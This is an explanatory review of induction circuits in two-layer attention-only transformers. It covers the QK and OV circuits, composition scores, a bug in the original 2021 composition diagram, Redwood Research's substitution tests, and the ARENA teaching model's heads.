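# Independent replications of induction circuits in two-layer attention-only transformers

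## The induction circuit and how it is measured

An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads in a transformer language model that lets the model continue a passage that appeared earlier in the same text. If "A B" occurs and "A" later appears again, the circuit raises the probability that "B" follows, whatever A and B are. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first described the circuit in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which traced the mechanism through the weights of a small model with two attention layers. Others have since searched for it in other small models, using different data, random seeds and position encodings. How much their results tell us depends on what they measured, and understanding the measurements requires knowing the parts of the model.

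### The two-layer attention-only transformer

The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in Anthropic's small models). At every position, it outputs a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

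An embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector, typically of 768 numbers in these models. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every attention head reads from and adds to. Two layers of attention heads, usually twelve to a layer, add their outputs to the stream, and an unembedding matrix W_U converts the final vector into logits. Attention-only transformers leave out the layers of neurons that ordinary transformers have between attention layers, so one can follow a token from input to output by multiplying matrices.

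A head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. Write x_i for the residual stream at the current position and x_j for the stream at some candidate position, which may be an earlier one or the current one itself. The head computes a score for each candidate,

`score(i, j) = x_i^T W_QK x_j`, with `W_QK = W_Q^T W_K`,

and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. These weights are the attention pattern. The head then adds `W_OV x_j`, with `W_OV = W_O W_V`, to the stream at position i, in proportion to the weight on j. So the four matrices matter only through two products. The QK circuit sets how strongly one position attends to another, and the OV circuit sets what the head writes once it attends there. Elhage and colleagues justify studying the two apart with a thought experiment: run the model once and record its attention patterns, then run it again with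 those patterns held fixed. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens (leaving aside a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which multiplies each vector by a common factor).

One layer is too few for induction. The score must depend on the token before the candidate, but in the first layer x_j carries only the token at position j, so the score can depend only on the two tokens involved. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this reasoning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by making each key a learned blend of the keys at its own position and the previous one. With this change, one-layer models learned to use long contexts, which ordinary one-layer models barely do.

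### A B C A, position by position

Suppose the model has read a special start token, as Anthropic's models do, followed by A B C A, and the correct next token is B. The induction circuit predicts B using two attention heads. A previous-token head in the first layer attends mainly to the token immediately before the current one. An induction head in the second layer attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token, here B, and raises the probability that B comes next.

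| Position | Token here | What the previous-token head adds | Match with the query "A" from position 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | "the token before was the start token" | no |
| 2 | B | "the token before was A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "the token before was B" | no |
| 4 | A | "the token before was C" | no |

At position 2, the previous-token head reads A from position 1 and adds a transformed copy of it to the stream. The vector at position 2 must then hold information about both A and B and keep the two distinct. *How do induction heads actually work in transformers*, a LessWrong post, offers the hypothesis that B occupies only some of the stream's dimensions and the head writes a compressed copy of A into dimensions that B leaves free. The stream has room for this because a head with 64-dimensional values can write into at most 64 of the 768 dimensions.

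In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 builds its query from the token there, A. It builds its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 2 encodes A, the token at position 1, and matches the query. Position 1 also holds an A, but its key encodes the start token, so it doesn't match. K-composition is when a later head builds its keys from what an earlier head wrote into the residual stream, as happens here. If the match adds 5 to the score for position 2 and the other four candidates, including the start token, stay at 0, softmax gives position 2 about 97% of the attention.

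The induction head matches on A at position 2 but copies B, the token at that position. Its value there comes from B and, after the unembedding, raises the logit of B.

Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads attend to the start token when the current token has not appeared earlier in the context. The start token's value vector is small, so attending to it adds little to the residual stream. An attention pattern alone can therefore make a head's contribution look larger than it is.

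Some models produce the same behaviour by copying positions instead of tokens. The companion exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread include a hand-built version of this method. The 2021 models could not use it because they added position information only where a head computes queries and keys, never to the residual stream.

### Reading the circuit in the weights

The walkthrough implies two predictions about the weights. Anyone with a trained model can check both by multiplying the relevant circuit out through the embeddings, which gives a matrix whose rows and columns are vocabulary tokens.

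For copying, the matrix is

`W_U W_OV W_E`.

The matrix's column for B lists how much each logit changes when the head puts all its attention on B. If the head copies, the largest number in that column is in the row for B. The same holds for every other token, so a plot of the matrix shows a bright diagonal.

For matching, with "prev" for the previous-token head and "ind" for the induction head, it is

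`W_E^T W_QK(ind) W_OV(prev) W_E`.

Read from right to left, this product embeds the token before a candidate position, applies the previous-token head's transformation, and compares the result with the embedding of the current token. Rows are current tokens and columns are predecessors. In the example, the entry in row A, column A is the boost to position 2, and the entry in row A, column B is the (ideally low) score for position 3. A clean diagonal means that each token's query responds most to a predecessor that is the same token. Softmax compares candidates for one query at a time, so scores should be compared within a row here and within a column in the copying matrix.

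Each matrix is about 50,000 by 50,000 but has rank at most 64, because it passes through a head with 64 dimensions. That rank is far too low for an identity matrix, so even a "clean" diagonal has nonzero entries around it. The matrix can still give each token a larger entry with itself than with any other token, which is enough for the circuit. The matching matrix describes only one path to the induction head's scores, which also depend on the candidate token itself and on what other first-layer heads have written. A good diagonal therefore shows that the weights contain the circuit, but not how much the model relies on it.

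Before multiplying anything out, a researcher has to know which heads to pair. The composition score is a cheap first filter:

`||W_QK(ind) W_OV(prev)|| / ( ||W_QK(ind)|| × ||W_OV(prev)|| )`,

where the bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. That is the version for keys; for queries one transposes W_QK, and for values one puts the later head's W_OV in its place. Unrelated matrices do not score zero, since any two subspaces overlap a little by accident, so Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. For randomly oriented matrices in a stream of d dimensions the squared score averages 1/d, which puts the baseline near 0.036 when d is 768. At the other end, two heads that used exactly the same 64 dimensions, all equally strongly, would score 1/√64, or 0.125. Numbers that look tiny can thus mean a close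 connection. The score measures only size, though. Two heads may compose strongly and still match the wrong tokens, so a high score is a reason to go on and compute the matching matrix.

### Four measurements

The induction score is computed from attention patterns alone, without access to the weights. The researcher draws a block of random tokens, repeats it, and feeds the sequence to the model. Unless a token happens to repeat within a block, each position in the second block has exactly one correct target, the position after the earlier copy of the current token. The score is the head's average attention to that target. Using random tokens rules out the explanation that the model has memorised which words tend to follow which. With a block of 50 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014, while a perfect induction head would score 1.

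Olsson and colleagues call this quantity prefix matching, and their definition of an induction head also requires that the head raise the logit of the token it attends to. In a 40-layer model, they describe a head that helps with translation and scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on their copying test. A high induction score alone therefore shows that a head attends to the right token, but not that it raises that token's logit.

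The copying score, which summarises the OV side, is the sum of the eigenvalues of a head's token-to-token OV matrix divided by the sum of their absolute values. An eigenvector of that matrix is a weighted combination of tokens that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue therefore describes a group of tokens that raise their own logits. In random matrices positive and negative eigenvalues balance, so the score is near 0, while a score of 1 means that all the eigenvalues are positive. The score takes little compute because moving the last factor of a matrix product to the front leaves the non-zero eigenvalues unchanged, which reduces a 50,000 by 50,000 problem to 64 by 64. Olsson and colleagues' separate test of copying, which uses a head's observed outputs, correlates well with the copying score in small attention-only models.

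Still, a score of 1 does not guarantee that every token copies itself. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and this OV matrix:

| | Head attends to token 1 | Head attends to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit of token 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Change in logit of token 2 | −3 | 4 |

The eigenvalues solve λ² − 3λ + 2 = 0, so they are 1 and 2, and the copying score is 3/3 = 1. Yet attending to token 1 lowers token 1's own logit. With only two tokens, this still favours token 1, because token 2's logit falls further and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If we add a third token that raises its own logit by 1 and affects nothing else, the eigenvalues become 1, 1 and 2 and the score remains 1, but attending to token 1 now favours token 3 most.

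The problem arises when the eigenvectors are not orthogonal, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. They called positive eigenvalues evidence that a matrix is "copying on average", which is almost literally true because the eigenvalues and the diagonal entries have the same sum. That sum can be positive even when the matrix fails to copy some individual tokens.

Diagonal accuracy is the share of vocabulary tokens whose largest entry in a token-to-token matrix is the one for the token itself. In the three-token example, it is two out of three. Chance level for a real vocabulary is about 1 in 50,000, so even a modest percentage is far above chance. The measure gives a head no credit if its largest entry for "Ralph" is the same name preceded by a space. Elhage and colleagues suggest counting the few largest entries to allow for such near-duplicates. The measure also ignores how far the largest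 entry exceeds the others and how often each token occurs, so a rare token counts as much as a comma.

These three numbers don't measure how much the model's performance depends on the head. Researchers test that with ablation, which means removing or replacing a component's output and measuring the change in performance. The result can depend on the type of ablation. Olsson and colleagues distinguish a full ablation, which deletes everything a head contributes, from a pattern-preserving one, which deletes its contribution to later heads' outputs but leaves their attention patterns unchanged. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head acts by shaping the induction head's attention pattern, so a pattern-preserving ablation would make it look nearly useless even though a full ablation would break the circuit.

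The choice of measure also matters. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and removing most heads other than the induction heads widened this gap. They suspect that the damaged models became worse at ordinary prediction, so copying from context could help more.

### What makes a replication independent

The meaning of a second positive result depends on what changed between the two studies. If the weights come from a new training run, with a different seed or different data, the circuit is less likely to be an accident of one run. New code reduces the risk that a programming error produced the result. This is a practical concern here, because a bug in a library that Anthropic's researchers had written for this work distorted one diagram in the 2021 paper. Different researchers also have different habits in choosing which heads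 to examine and when to stop looking.

Few studies vary every condition at once. Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models, far more than anyone had before, but they trained each only once, and all models that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order. Their survey is therefore good evidence across sizes and architectures but weak evidence about seeds. They also invited two outsiders to comment in the paper because both were already working on induction heads. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported on two-layer attention-only transformers, the closest match to the original. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam, searched the publicly available GPT-2 and GPT-Neo models, which had no connection with Anthropic. He took his criterion for an induction head from the paper he was checking, so his result tests whether such heads exist elsewhere, but not whether the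 criterion is a good one.

Some replications also differ from the original work in scale and setting. For example, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* uses a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, while Anthropic's models usually had twelve. It labels heads by layer and number, counting both from zero, so head 1.4 is the fifth head of the second layer.

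## The original two-layer model and its corrected composition diagram

Elhage and colleagues based their account of the induction circuit on one trained model, which Nelson Elhage built and Chris Olah and Neel Nanda analysed. It had two layers of twelve 64-dimensional heads and a context length of 2,048 tokens. The 24 heads held about 4.7 million weights, and the embedding and unembedding matrices together held about sixteen times as many. The researchers chose this model because it seemed to be the simplest case they could find of heads working together, so there was little reason to expect other models to be as simple.

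### From the diagram to the weights

The researchers began with a composition diagram, for which they computed three composition scores for each of the 144 pairs of a first-layer and a second-layer head, one each for queries, keys and values. Only the key scores for one first-layer head stood out. That head attends mainly to the previous token and, more weakly, to the current token and the one two back. The second-layer heads that build their keys from its output became the candidates for induction heads.

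Most other heads showed much less composition than random matrices would. Elhage and colleagues interpreted them as skip-trigram heads, which work independently of other heads. Such a head attends from the current token to an earlier one and uses both to adjust the odds of the next token. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", the head might make "mind" more likely.

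Elhage and colleagues then examined the candidate heads on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. The heads often attended to an earlier instance of the next token, as in the pieces of the name "Dursley". To avoid being misled by attention to the start token, the researchers multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position. They acknowledged that one famous paragraph is thin evidence, so they also drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. The heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy. The researchers presented this result as a plot of attention patterns, which readers judge by eye.

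The researchers then checked the weights. For each head, they computed the copying score and the same ratio for the matching matrix. They plotted every head with these two numbers as coordinates, and all the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both are most positive. The researchers weren't confident that eigenvalues were the best summary.

The researchers argued that this evidence is not circular, even though they had selected these heads for their strong K-composition and the matching matrix is built from the same weights, because the composition score measures only size. A strong connection could just as well have produced negative eigenvalues, which would make a token's query avoid positions that follow an earlier copy of it. The selection also did not require the OV circuits to copy.

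There remained the possibility that heads pass information along in chains. In V-composition, a second-layer head copies what a first-layer head has already written, so that the two act like one extra head. The model has 144 such potential pairs, and even if each contributes little, they might matter together. Elhage and colleagues tested this by running the model repeatedly:

- In the first run they recorded all the attention patterns, and they forced the model to reuse these patterns in every later run.
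- In the second they saved each head's output but kept it out of the residual stream. Only the direct path from embedding to unembedding was left to make predictions.
- In the third they added the saved outputs back. The heads had computed these from bare embeddings, so this restored what each head contributes by itself but no chains.
- In the fourth they added the outputs saved during the third run, which do include chains. For a two-layer model this restores everything.

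Prediction improved only slightly between the third and fourth runs, and this improvement measures the contribution of all the chains together. A further breakdown suggested that the second-layer heads' own contributions were most worth studying. Because the attention patterns stay fixed, the test doesn't measure composition through queries or keys. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that chains might matter more in other models, especially larger ones.

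### Five claims to check

The 2021 account of this model comes down to five claims that someone with another model can test:

1. **One previous-token head.** A single first-layer head supplies all the induction heads with the information they need about preceding tokens.
2. **Composition almost only through keys.** The induction heads read that information into their keys, with no significant Q- or V-composition.
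3. **Identical tokens match.** The matching matrix gives high scores where the current token and the candidate's predecessor are the same.
4. **The OV circuits copy.** When an induction head attends to a token, it raises that token's logit.
5. **The remaining heads act alone.** They behave as separate skip-trigram heads.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that small models "often (though not always)" have this simple layout, and they called K-composition with a previous-token head the minimal way to make an induction head. They had seen other two-layer models develop a head that attends a bit further back than the previous token, presumably so that some induction heads could match on more context. A replication that finds such a head is therefore consistent with the paper's general account, even though it contradicts the description of this one model.

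### What the bug did

The composition diagram in Elhage and colleagues' paper, on which the claims about which heads feed into which were based, was wrong. Olah later added a correction to the paper that traced the error to the team's library for multiplying low-rank matrices.

The library saved time by reordering products. This is legitimate for a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Written out,

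`Tr(AB) = Σ_i Σ_j A_ij B_ji`,

and exchanging the two sums gives Tr(BA). The non-zero eigenvalues also survive the reordering, which is why the copying score is cheap to compute. But the library also reordered the product when it computed a Frobenius norm. Olah's guess is that whoever wrote the code carried the rule for eigenvalues over to singular values, which determine the norm and do not obey it.

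Two small matrices are enough to show the problem:

`A = [[0,1],[0,0]]` and `B = [[1,0],[0,0]]`.

Multiplying them in the two possible orders gives

`AB = [[0,0],[0,0]]` and `BA = [[0,1],[0,0]]`.

Both products have trace 0 and only zero eigenvalues, but the Frobenius norm of AB is 0 and that of BA is 1. In each product, the matrix on the right acts first. B keeps the first coordinate and discards the second, while A reads the second coordinate and writes it into the first. In AB, A reads the coordinate that B has already discarded, so the product is zero. In BA, A writes into the first coordinate, which B then keeps. The norm of a product depends on how well the output of one matrix lines up with the input of the next, so reordering the matrices can change it.

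For K-composition, the researchers meant to compute

`||W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V||`,

where W_Q and W_K belong to the second-layer head and W_O and W_V to the first-layer head. The library instead returned one of

`||W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T||` or `||W_V W_Q^T W_K W_O||`.

All three versions contain W_K W_O, the K-composition term, which compares the directions the earlier head writes to with those the later head's keys read from. Only the two faulty versions contain W_V W_Q^T, which compares the directions the earlier head reads from with those the later head's query reads from.

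In an induction circuit these directions should agree, because the circuit compares the token that the previous-token head picks up with the token in the query. So the faulty number was large only for pairs of heads that compose and also look for the same kind of information. Olah describes it as measuring how much the induction head's query draws on the subspace that the previous-token head moved data into. Going by the matrices, "from" would be more accurate than "into", since a head reads with W_V.

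The correct score is blind to this agreement. Writing M for W_K W_O, its square is

`Tr(M^T (W_Q W_Q^T) M (W_V W_V^T))`.

Here W_Q and W_V each appear only beside their own transposes, so the result doesn't depend on whether they read from the same directions. The reordering is valid once the squared norm is written as a trace, and because every factor is 64 by 64, it also gives a fast way to compute the right answer.

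The bug slightly weakens the reply to the charge of circularity. That reply depended on the researchers having selected heads only for the size of their composition, but the score they used also favoured one ingredient of token matching. Leaving the embeddings aside, a pair with a faulty score near zero must also have eigenvalues near zero, so the selection tended to exclude pairs that could not match tokens. It did not select for the sign of the eigenvalues, however, because reversing the sign of every entry in W_Q turns all the positive eigenvalues negative and leaves the faulty score unchanged. The positive eigenvalues were therefore still a real finding, and so was the copying by the OV circuits, which the faulty K-composition score does not involve.

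### What the corrected diagram adds

K-composition with the previous-token head is as important in the corrected diagram as in the original. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also use the output of a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

A head like this could help an induction head match more than one token. Suppose the text contains A B C and later X B D, and the model has now read A B again. Matching on B alone leaves C and D tied. If the induction head's query also includes the token before the current B, and its keys include the token two places before each candidate, then C gets a second match (on A) and D does not. Elhage and colleagues had already described this combination for other two-layer models. It needs Q-composition as well as K-composition because the query must include an earlier head's output. A composition score cannot show whether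 the two heads in this model actually use the extra input this way.

The claim of a single supplier is therefore wrong even for the model it was based on, though the previous-token head is still the main supplier. The claim that the remaining heads act alone is also wrong for at least one first-layer head. The finding that chained copying matters little is better supported, because it also rests on the repeated runs, which measured predictions and did not depend on the diagram. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues loosened the claim that heads compose almost only through keys, writing that prefix matching uses K-composition and, to a lesser extent, Q-composition.

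Outside evidence soon conflicted on how many heads take part. Redwood Research, in a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, often found just one head of each kind, but an openly available two-layer model has a second backward-looking head much like the one in the corrected diagram.

Even when computed correctly, the composition score gives the most weight to the directions in which a head's matrices are strongest, as Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. Suppose a head writes one direction ten times as strongly as each of its other 63. That direction accounts for 100/163, or about 61%, of the squared size of its output matrix, so a later head that reads only this direction can still get a high score. A broad but weak connection, meanwhile, may look unimportant. Yamagiwa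 and colleagues also found that scores changed substantially after a routine preprocessing step that simplifies the weights. A faint line in a composition diagram is therefore poor evidence that two heads don't interact, which matters most for the claim that the remaining heads act alone.

### Behaviour against weights in 2022

The 2021 analysis identified heads from their weights, but most later studies identify them from their behaviour. If the two methods picked out different heads, a high induction score in another model would provide little evidence about the original circuit. Olsson and colleagues compared the methods in a new set of small attention-only models, with one to six layers and twelve heads per layer.

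On the behavioural side they computed three scores for each head, averaging each over ten examples:

| Score | Input | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix matching | 25 random tokens, repeated four times after a start token | Average attention to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one |
| Copying | 25 random tokens | How much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to, relative to all the tokens in the sample |
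| Previous-token attention | Text from the training distribution | Average attention to the token immediately before |

For the random sequences they left out the most common and the least common tokens.

The copying test correlates well with the copying score, but prefix matching was harder to check because the relevant weights are spread over two heads, and one first has to decide which earlier head to pair with each candidate. Olsson and colleagues avoided this choice by using every earlier head. They measured how much attention each one pays to the previous token on a sample text, computed the matching matrix for every pairing, and averaged the matrices in proportion to that attention. They used the trace of the averaged matrix to measure matching in the weights. The trace is large when tokens tend to match themselves and the earlier heads involved attend to the previous token. It also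 correlated well with prefix matching on random tokens. The shortcut that caused the error in the 2021 diagram would not affect this measure, because that reordering does not change the trace.

This agreement supports using behavioural scores to find the circuit in small attention-only models. It is less informative about how completely the simple circuit explains a head, because the trace, like the matching matrix, leaves out the other paths to a head's scores. A head that also matched longer patterns through Q-composition could score well on both measures, and the correlation would not reveal this additional matching. The trace is also not adjusted for the size of the weights, so two heads with identical attention patterns can have quite different traces.

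Olsson and colleagues also reported that every induction head in the small models of the 2021 paper has both the matching term in its QK circuit and a copying OV circuit with positive eigenvalues. The 2021 paper had fully reverse-engineered only one induction head. Olsson and colleagues said they had since done the same for others but did not publish those analyses with the claim, so the published evidence for most of the heads consisted of summary scores.

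## Redwood Research's replication with idealised attention patterns

In a March 2022 comment on the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis wrote that induction heads appeared reliably in the two-layer models at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The previous-token heads were in the first layer and the induction heads in the second, often one of each. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) describes a two-layer model with one previous-token head and two induction heads, which the researchers identified by eye from attention patterns. Redwood also catalogued other kinds of heads, including skip-trigram heads.

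These results agree with the 2021 account. Scherlis went further by measuring how much of a head's usefulness a simple description of its attention can explain.

### The substitution test

The test uses the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. Lower is better. For each head, the test has four steps:

1. Run the intact model on some text and record the loss.
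2. Ablate the head and record the new loss. The increase is what the head is worth to the model.
3. Restore the head, but replace its attention scores with scores from a hand-written rule. The OV circuit stays as training left it, so only the choice of where to attend changes.
4. Record the loss again and work out how much of the increase the rule has undone.

As a formula,

`recovered = (L_ablated − L_rule) / (L_ablated − L_intact)`.

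A rule that works as well as the learned attention pattern recovers 100%, one that works only as well as deleting the head recovers 0%, and one that works worse than deleting the head gets a negative value.

A rule that the previous-token head attends only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference. For the induction head, the rule was to attend to the first token of the text and to any token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. This recovered about 65%. Redwood's induction heads also matched on two tokens at once, and adding such matches to the rule recovered a further 10%.

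Scherlis gave only percentages, so the losses here are made up. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.00 and ablating the induction head raises it to 3.40. The first rule undoes 65% of the 0.40 increase, or 0.26, which leaves a loss of 3.14.

| Induction head's attention | Recovered | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (intact model) | 100% | 3.00 | 5.0% |
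| First token, exact matches and two-token matches | 75% | 3.10 | 4.5% |
| First token and exact matches | 65% | 3.14 | 4.3% |
| None (head ablated) | 0% | 3.40 | 3.3% |

The rule includes the first token because induction heads attend there when nothing matches. If the first token's value vector is as small in Redwood's models as in Anthropic's, a head that always attended there would write almost nothing and recover close to 0%. In that case, the matches must account for nearly all of the 65%.

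The rule finds these matches by inspecting the text, bypassing the induction head's own QK circuit, so the test shows what the head attends to but not how it finds it. For the mechanism, Scherlis relied on the weights. He reported that K-composition with the previous-token head dominates the induction head's QK circuit, and that the induction head's OV circuit copies tokens, with some blurring between tokens of similar meaning. Together with the substitution results, this supports most of the 2021 account, though he published no copying scores or matching matrices to show how clean the circuits are.

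The percentages also depend on the ablation. Suppose again that the rule gives a loss of 3.14. If a gentler ablation, such as replacing the head's output with its average, raised the loss only to 3.30, the rule would recover 0.16 out of 0.30, or 53%. If a harsher one raised it to 3.60, the figure would be 77%. Scherlis did not say which kind Redwood used. The choice matters even more for the previous-token head, because a pattern-preserving ablation would miss most of its effect on the induction head, and the 99% would then describe only a small part of what the head does.

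A larger study suggests that a poor rule would not reach 65% by luck. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write short Python programs that imitate the attention patterns of heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B. Replacing a quarter of the heads, starting with those whose programs fit best, raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by as little as 16% on average, or about 0.15 in loss. When they used programs from the wrong category as a control, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. This was worse than deleting those heads, so a wrong attention pattern can easily score below zero, at least in these models.

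### The unexplained quarter

Redwood's rule leaves about a quarter of the induction head's contribution unexplained, even with two-token matches. Some of the unexplained part could be a finer kind of induction. A head might respond strongly to a repeated surname but weakly to a repeated comma, or prefer the most recent of several matches. It might also match near-duplicate tokens, which a rule based on exact matches would miss.

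Part of the gap could come from the rule's settings rather than from missing behaviour. The rule divides attention between the first token and the matches. If it gives the matches too much, the model becomes overconfident whenever a repeated token is followed by something new, and its loss rises even though the rule identifies the right targets.

The head may also do things unrelated to repetition. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post informed by six months of interpretability research at Redwood, says the two-head mechanism is probably the best short description of these heads, but that they also use many more paths whose function is unclear. It leaves open whether the mechanism is mostly right or only a small part of what the heads do. It also warns that tests on repeated random tokens can hide other behaviour, because such text gives a head little to do except induction.

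A later resampling study of a Redwood two-layer model also found that the simplest account was incomplete, recovering only 35% of the loss difference. That test restricted the inputs to the induction heads' queries, keys and values all at once, so its percentage isn't directly comparable with Scherlis's.

Scherlis's comment is one paragraph long and gives no code, model sizes, training data or number of seeds. It is good evidence that researchers outside Anthropic could find the circuit and that a simple attention rule captures much of what it does. It is much weaker evidence about how often training produces the circuit, because "reliably" could describe, for example, either five successes in five training runs or twenty in twenty. At the usual 95% confidence level, five in five is compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, and twenty in twenty with one as high as 14%.

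### Two tokens in one vector

Scherlis also reported that the previous-token head's OV circuit copies what the head has read into a new subspace, a set of directions in the residual stream other than those of the usual token embeddings. The induction head's QK circuit then translates this information back so the head can compare it with the current token's embedding.

The new subspace lets later heads distinguish "A B" from "B A". If the previous-token head simply added A's embedding to B's, the result would be the same for both orders.

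A stream with only four dimensions is enough to show the solution. Let the first two numbers hold the current token, with A as (1,0) and B as (0,1), and let the previous-token head write its copy into the last two. After the text A B A, leaving out the start token, the induction head compares the first two numbers of the current vector, (1,0), with the last two at each position:

| Position | Token | Vector after the first layer | Score for the query A |
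|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1,0,0,0) | 0 |
| 2 | B | (0,1,1,0) | 1 |
| 3 | A | (1,0,0,1) | 0 |

The head attends to position 2, and its OV circuit reads the first two numbers there, which hold B.

Theoretical work describes the same arrangement. In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), the first-layer head remaps the previous token's embedding through its OV circuit before the induction head uses it. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) extends the idea to longer chains of heads. In its example, the residual stream after two heads is a sum of eight embeddings, four for tokens and four for positions. The heads rotate the embeddings they write into separate subspaces, from which a third head could read any of them.

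Real models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens and many heads writing to the same stream, so it is less obvious that everything fits. The LessWrong post that proposed the compressed copy raises this as a problem for the usual explanation and identifies two bottlenecks, the shared vector at position 2 and the induction head's OV circuit, which has to pass B through perhaps 64 dimensions. Compressing A does little harm, since the head only needs to recognise it, and may even help the head match similar tokens. But B has to remain distinguishable from every other token in the vocabulary.

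The post considers two ways a model might do this. One is the compressed copy, in which A goes into dimensions that B leaves free. In the other, which needs no free dimensions, the previous-token head subtracts A, so position 2 holds B − A. The induction head can learn to recognise the negative trace of A, and it copies the whole of B − A to the final position. The residual stream there already contains A, so the sum is (B − A) + A = B. Both heads must preserve A accurately enough for it to cancel.

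Scherlis's finding favours the first hypothesis for Redwood's models, since subtraction would leave A in the usual embedding directions. But the strict form of that hypothesis is probably stronger than the circuit requires. A randomly oriented vector in a 768-dimensional stream has on average only a twelfth of its squared length in any given 64-dimensional subspace, so B could use the whole stream and still interfere only modestly with the copy of A.

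The post's author tested an openly available two-layer attention-only model trained by Neel Nanda, using sequences of random tokens containing the pair A B and ending in another A. The author measured induction strength, which is the log-odds of B as the next token minus its log-odds after shuffling everything except the final A. For instance, if B had a probability of 5% in the original order and 0.1% after shuffling, the induction strength would be about 4. Shuffling keeps B in the text, so a head that only favours tokens it has seen before gains little on this measure.

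Induction strength was fairly high for almost all of the 10,000 tokens tested, but it varied widely, about as much with the choice of A as with the choice of B. The author took this as evidence against the compressed copy, which should make B the critical token and so cause more variation with B. That inference is shaky because information about A also passes through narrow channels, first in the previous-token head's OV circuit and then in the induction head's QK circuit, so compression could degrade information about either token.

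In a second experiment, the tokens closest to B in the unembedding also became more likely. Their induction strength was roughly halfway between B's and that of random tokens. Induction strength dropped sharply from B to the nearest token, but only slightly from the nearest to the fifteenth nearest. The author took the spread to nearby tokens as a possible sign of compression and suspected that the sharp drop had a further cause, such as B's presence in the context.

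Geometry alone might produce much of this drop. If 50,000 tokens pointed in random directions in 64 dimensions, a token's nearest neighbour would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with it, and its fifteenth nearest about 0.4, while its similarity with itself is 1. A head that copied B through such a space would clearly favour B and give its neighbours a smaller, fairly even boost. Real embeddings aren't random, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that 64 dimensions can be enough to pick out a token, though with the kind of blurring that Scherlis found in the OV circuit.

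The experiments measure only the model's predictions, so they can't show where it stores A. That would require comparing the directions the previous-token head writes to with those of the token embeddings, as Scherlis's description implies Redwood did.

A larger model could also spread previous-token behaviour across several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares the subspaces that different heads' OV circuits read from and write to. The subspaces of the head with the strongest previous-token behaviour overlapped with those of two other heads in its layer about as much as random subspaces would, and less with those of the rest. The researchers concluded, on what they called weak evidence, that previous-token behaviour uses distinct subspaces in different heads. Several such heads could together carry more information about the previous token than one head can. Redwood's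 models often had a single previous-token head, and in that case most of the information presumably had to pass through one OV circuit.

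## The ARENA teaching model and its token-to-token matrices

Scherlis published his percentages without the models behind them, so nobody outside Redwood could check them. But anyone can download attn_only_2L_half, a two-layer attention-only transformer that students analyze in ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering. Chapter 1.2 of the course, Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability, starts with the model's attention patterns and ends with its token-to-token matrices.

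### The model

The ARENA model has almost the same design as the 2021 model, with two layers of twelve 64-dimensional heads, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and a context length of 2,048 tokens. Its 50,278-token vocabulary comes from GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model by the research group EleutherAI. It has no layers of neurons and, unlike Anthropic's models, no layer normalisation, so each head's direct effect on the logits is exactly additive.

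As in the 2021 models, position information enters only the queries and keys. This scheme, called Shortformer, makes it hard for the model to continue repeated text by copying positions. According to arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, an unsigned companion lesson to the chapter, induction heads form two to three times earlier in training under this scheme. The design therefore favours the induction circuit students are looking for.

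The weights are on Hugging Face in callummcdougall's *attn_only_2L_half*, which dates from January 2024. It contains a single 184 MB file of weights and no model card to record who trained the model or on what text. The model's roughly 84 million parameters would take up about 167 MB at two bytes each and twice that at four, so "half" in the name probably refers to half-precision numbers.

### Finding three heads

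Students feed the model a block of random tokens followed by the same block. In the first copy, every token is equally likely, so any model's expected average loss is at least the logarithm of 50,278, about 10.8. A much lower loss on the second copy shows that the model is using the earlier text, but doesn't show how.

They then compute an induction score for every head. According to arena-in-12-weeks, heads 1.4 and 1.10 usually score highly. The attention patterns show 0.7 as a prominent previous-token head. *Interpretability* (cohlem, 2025), a set of notes taken while learning the subject, assigns the same roles to these three heads, except in one line that lists the induction heads as 4 and 7, presumably by mistake.

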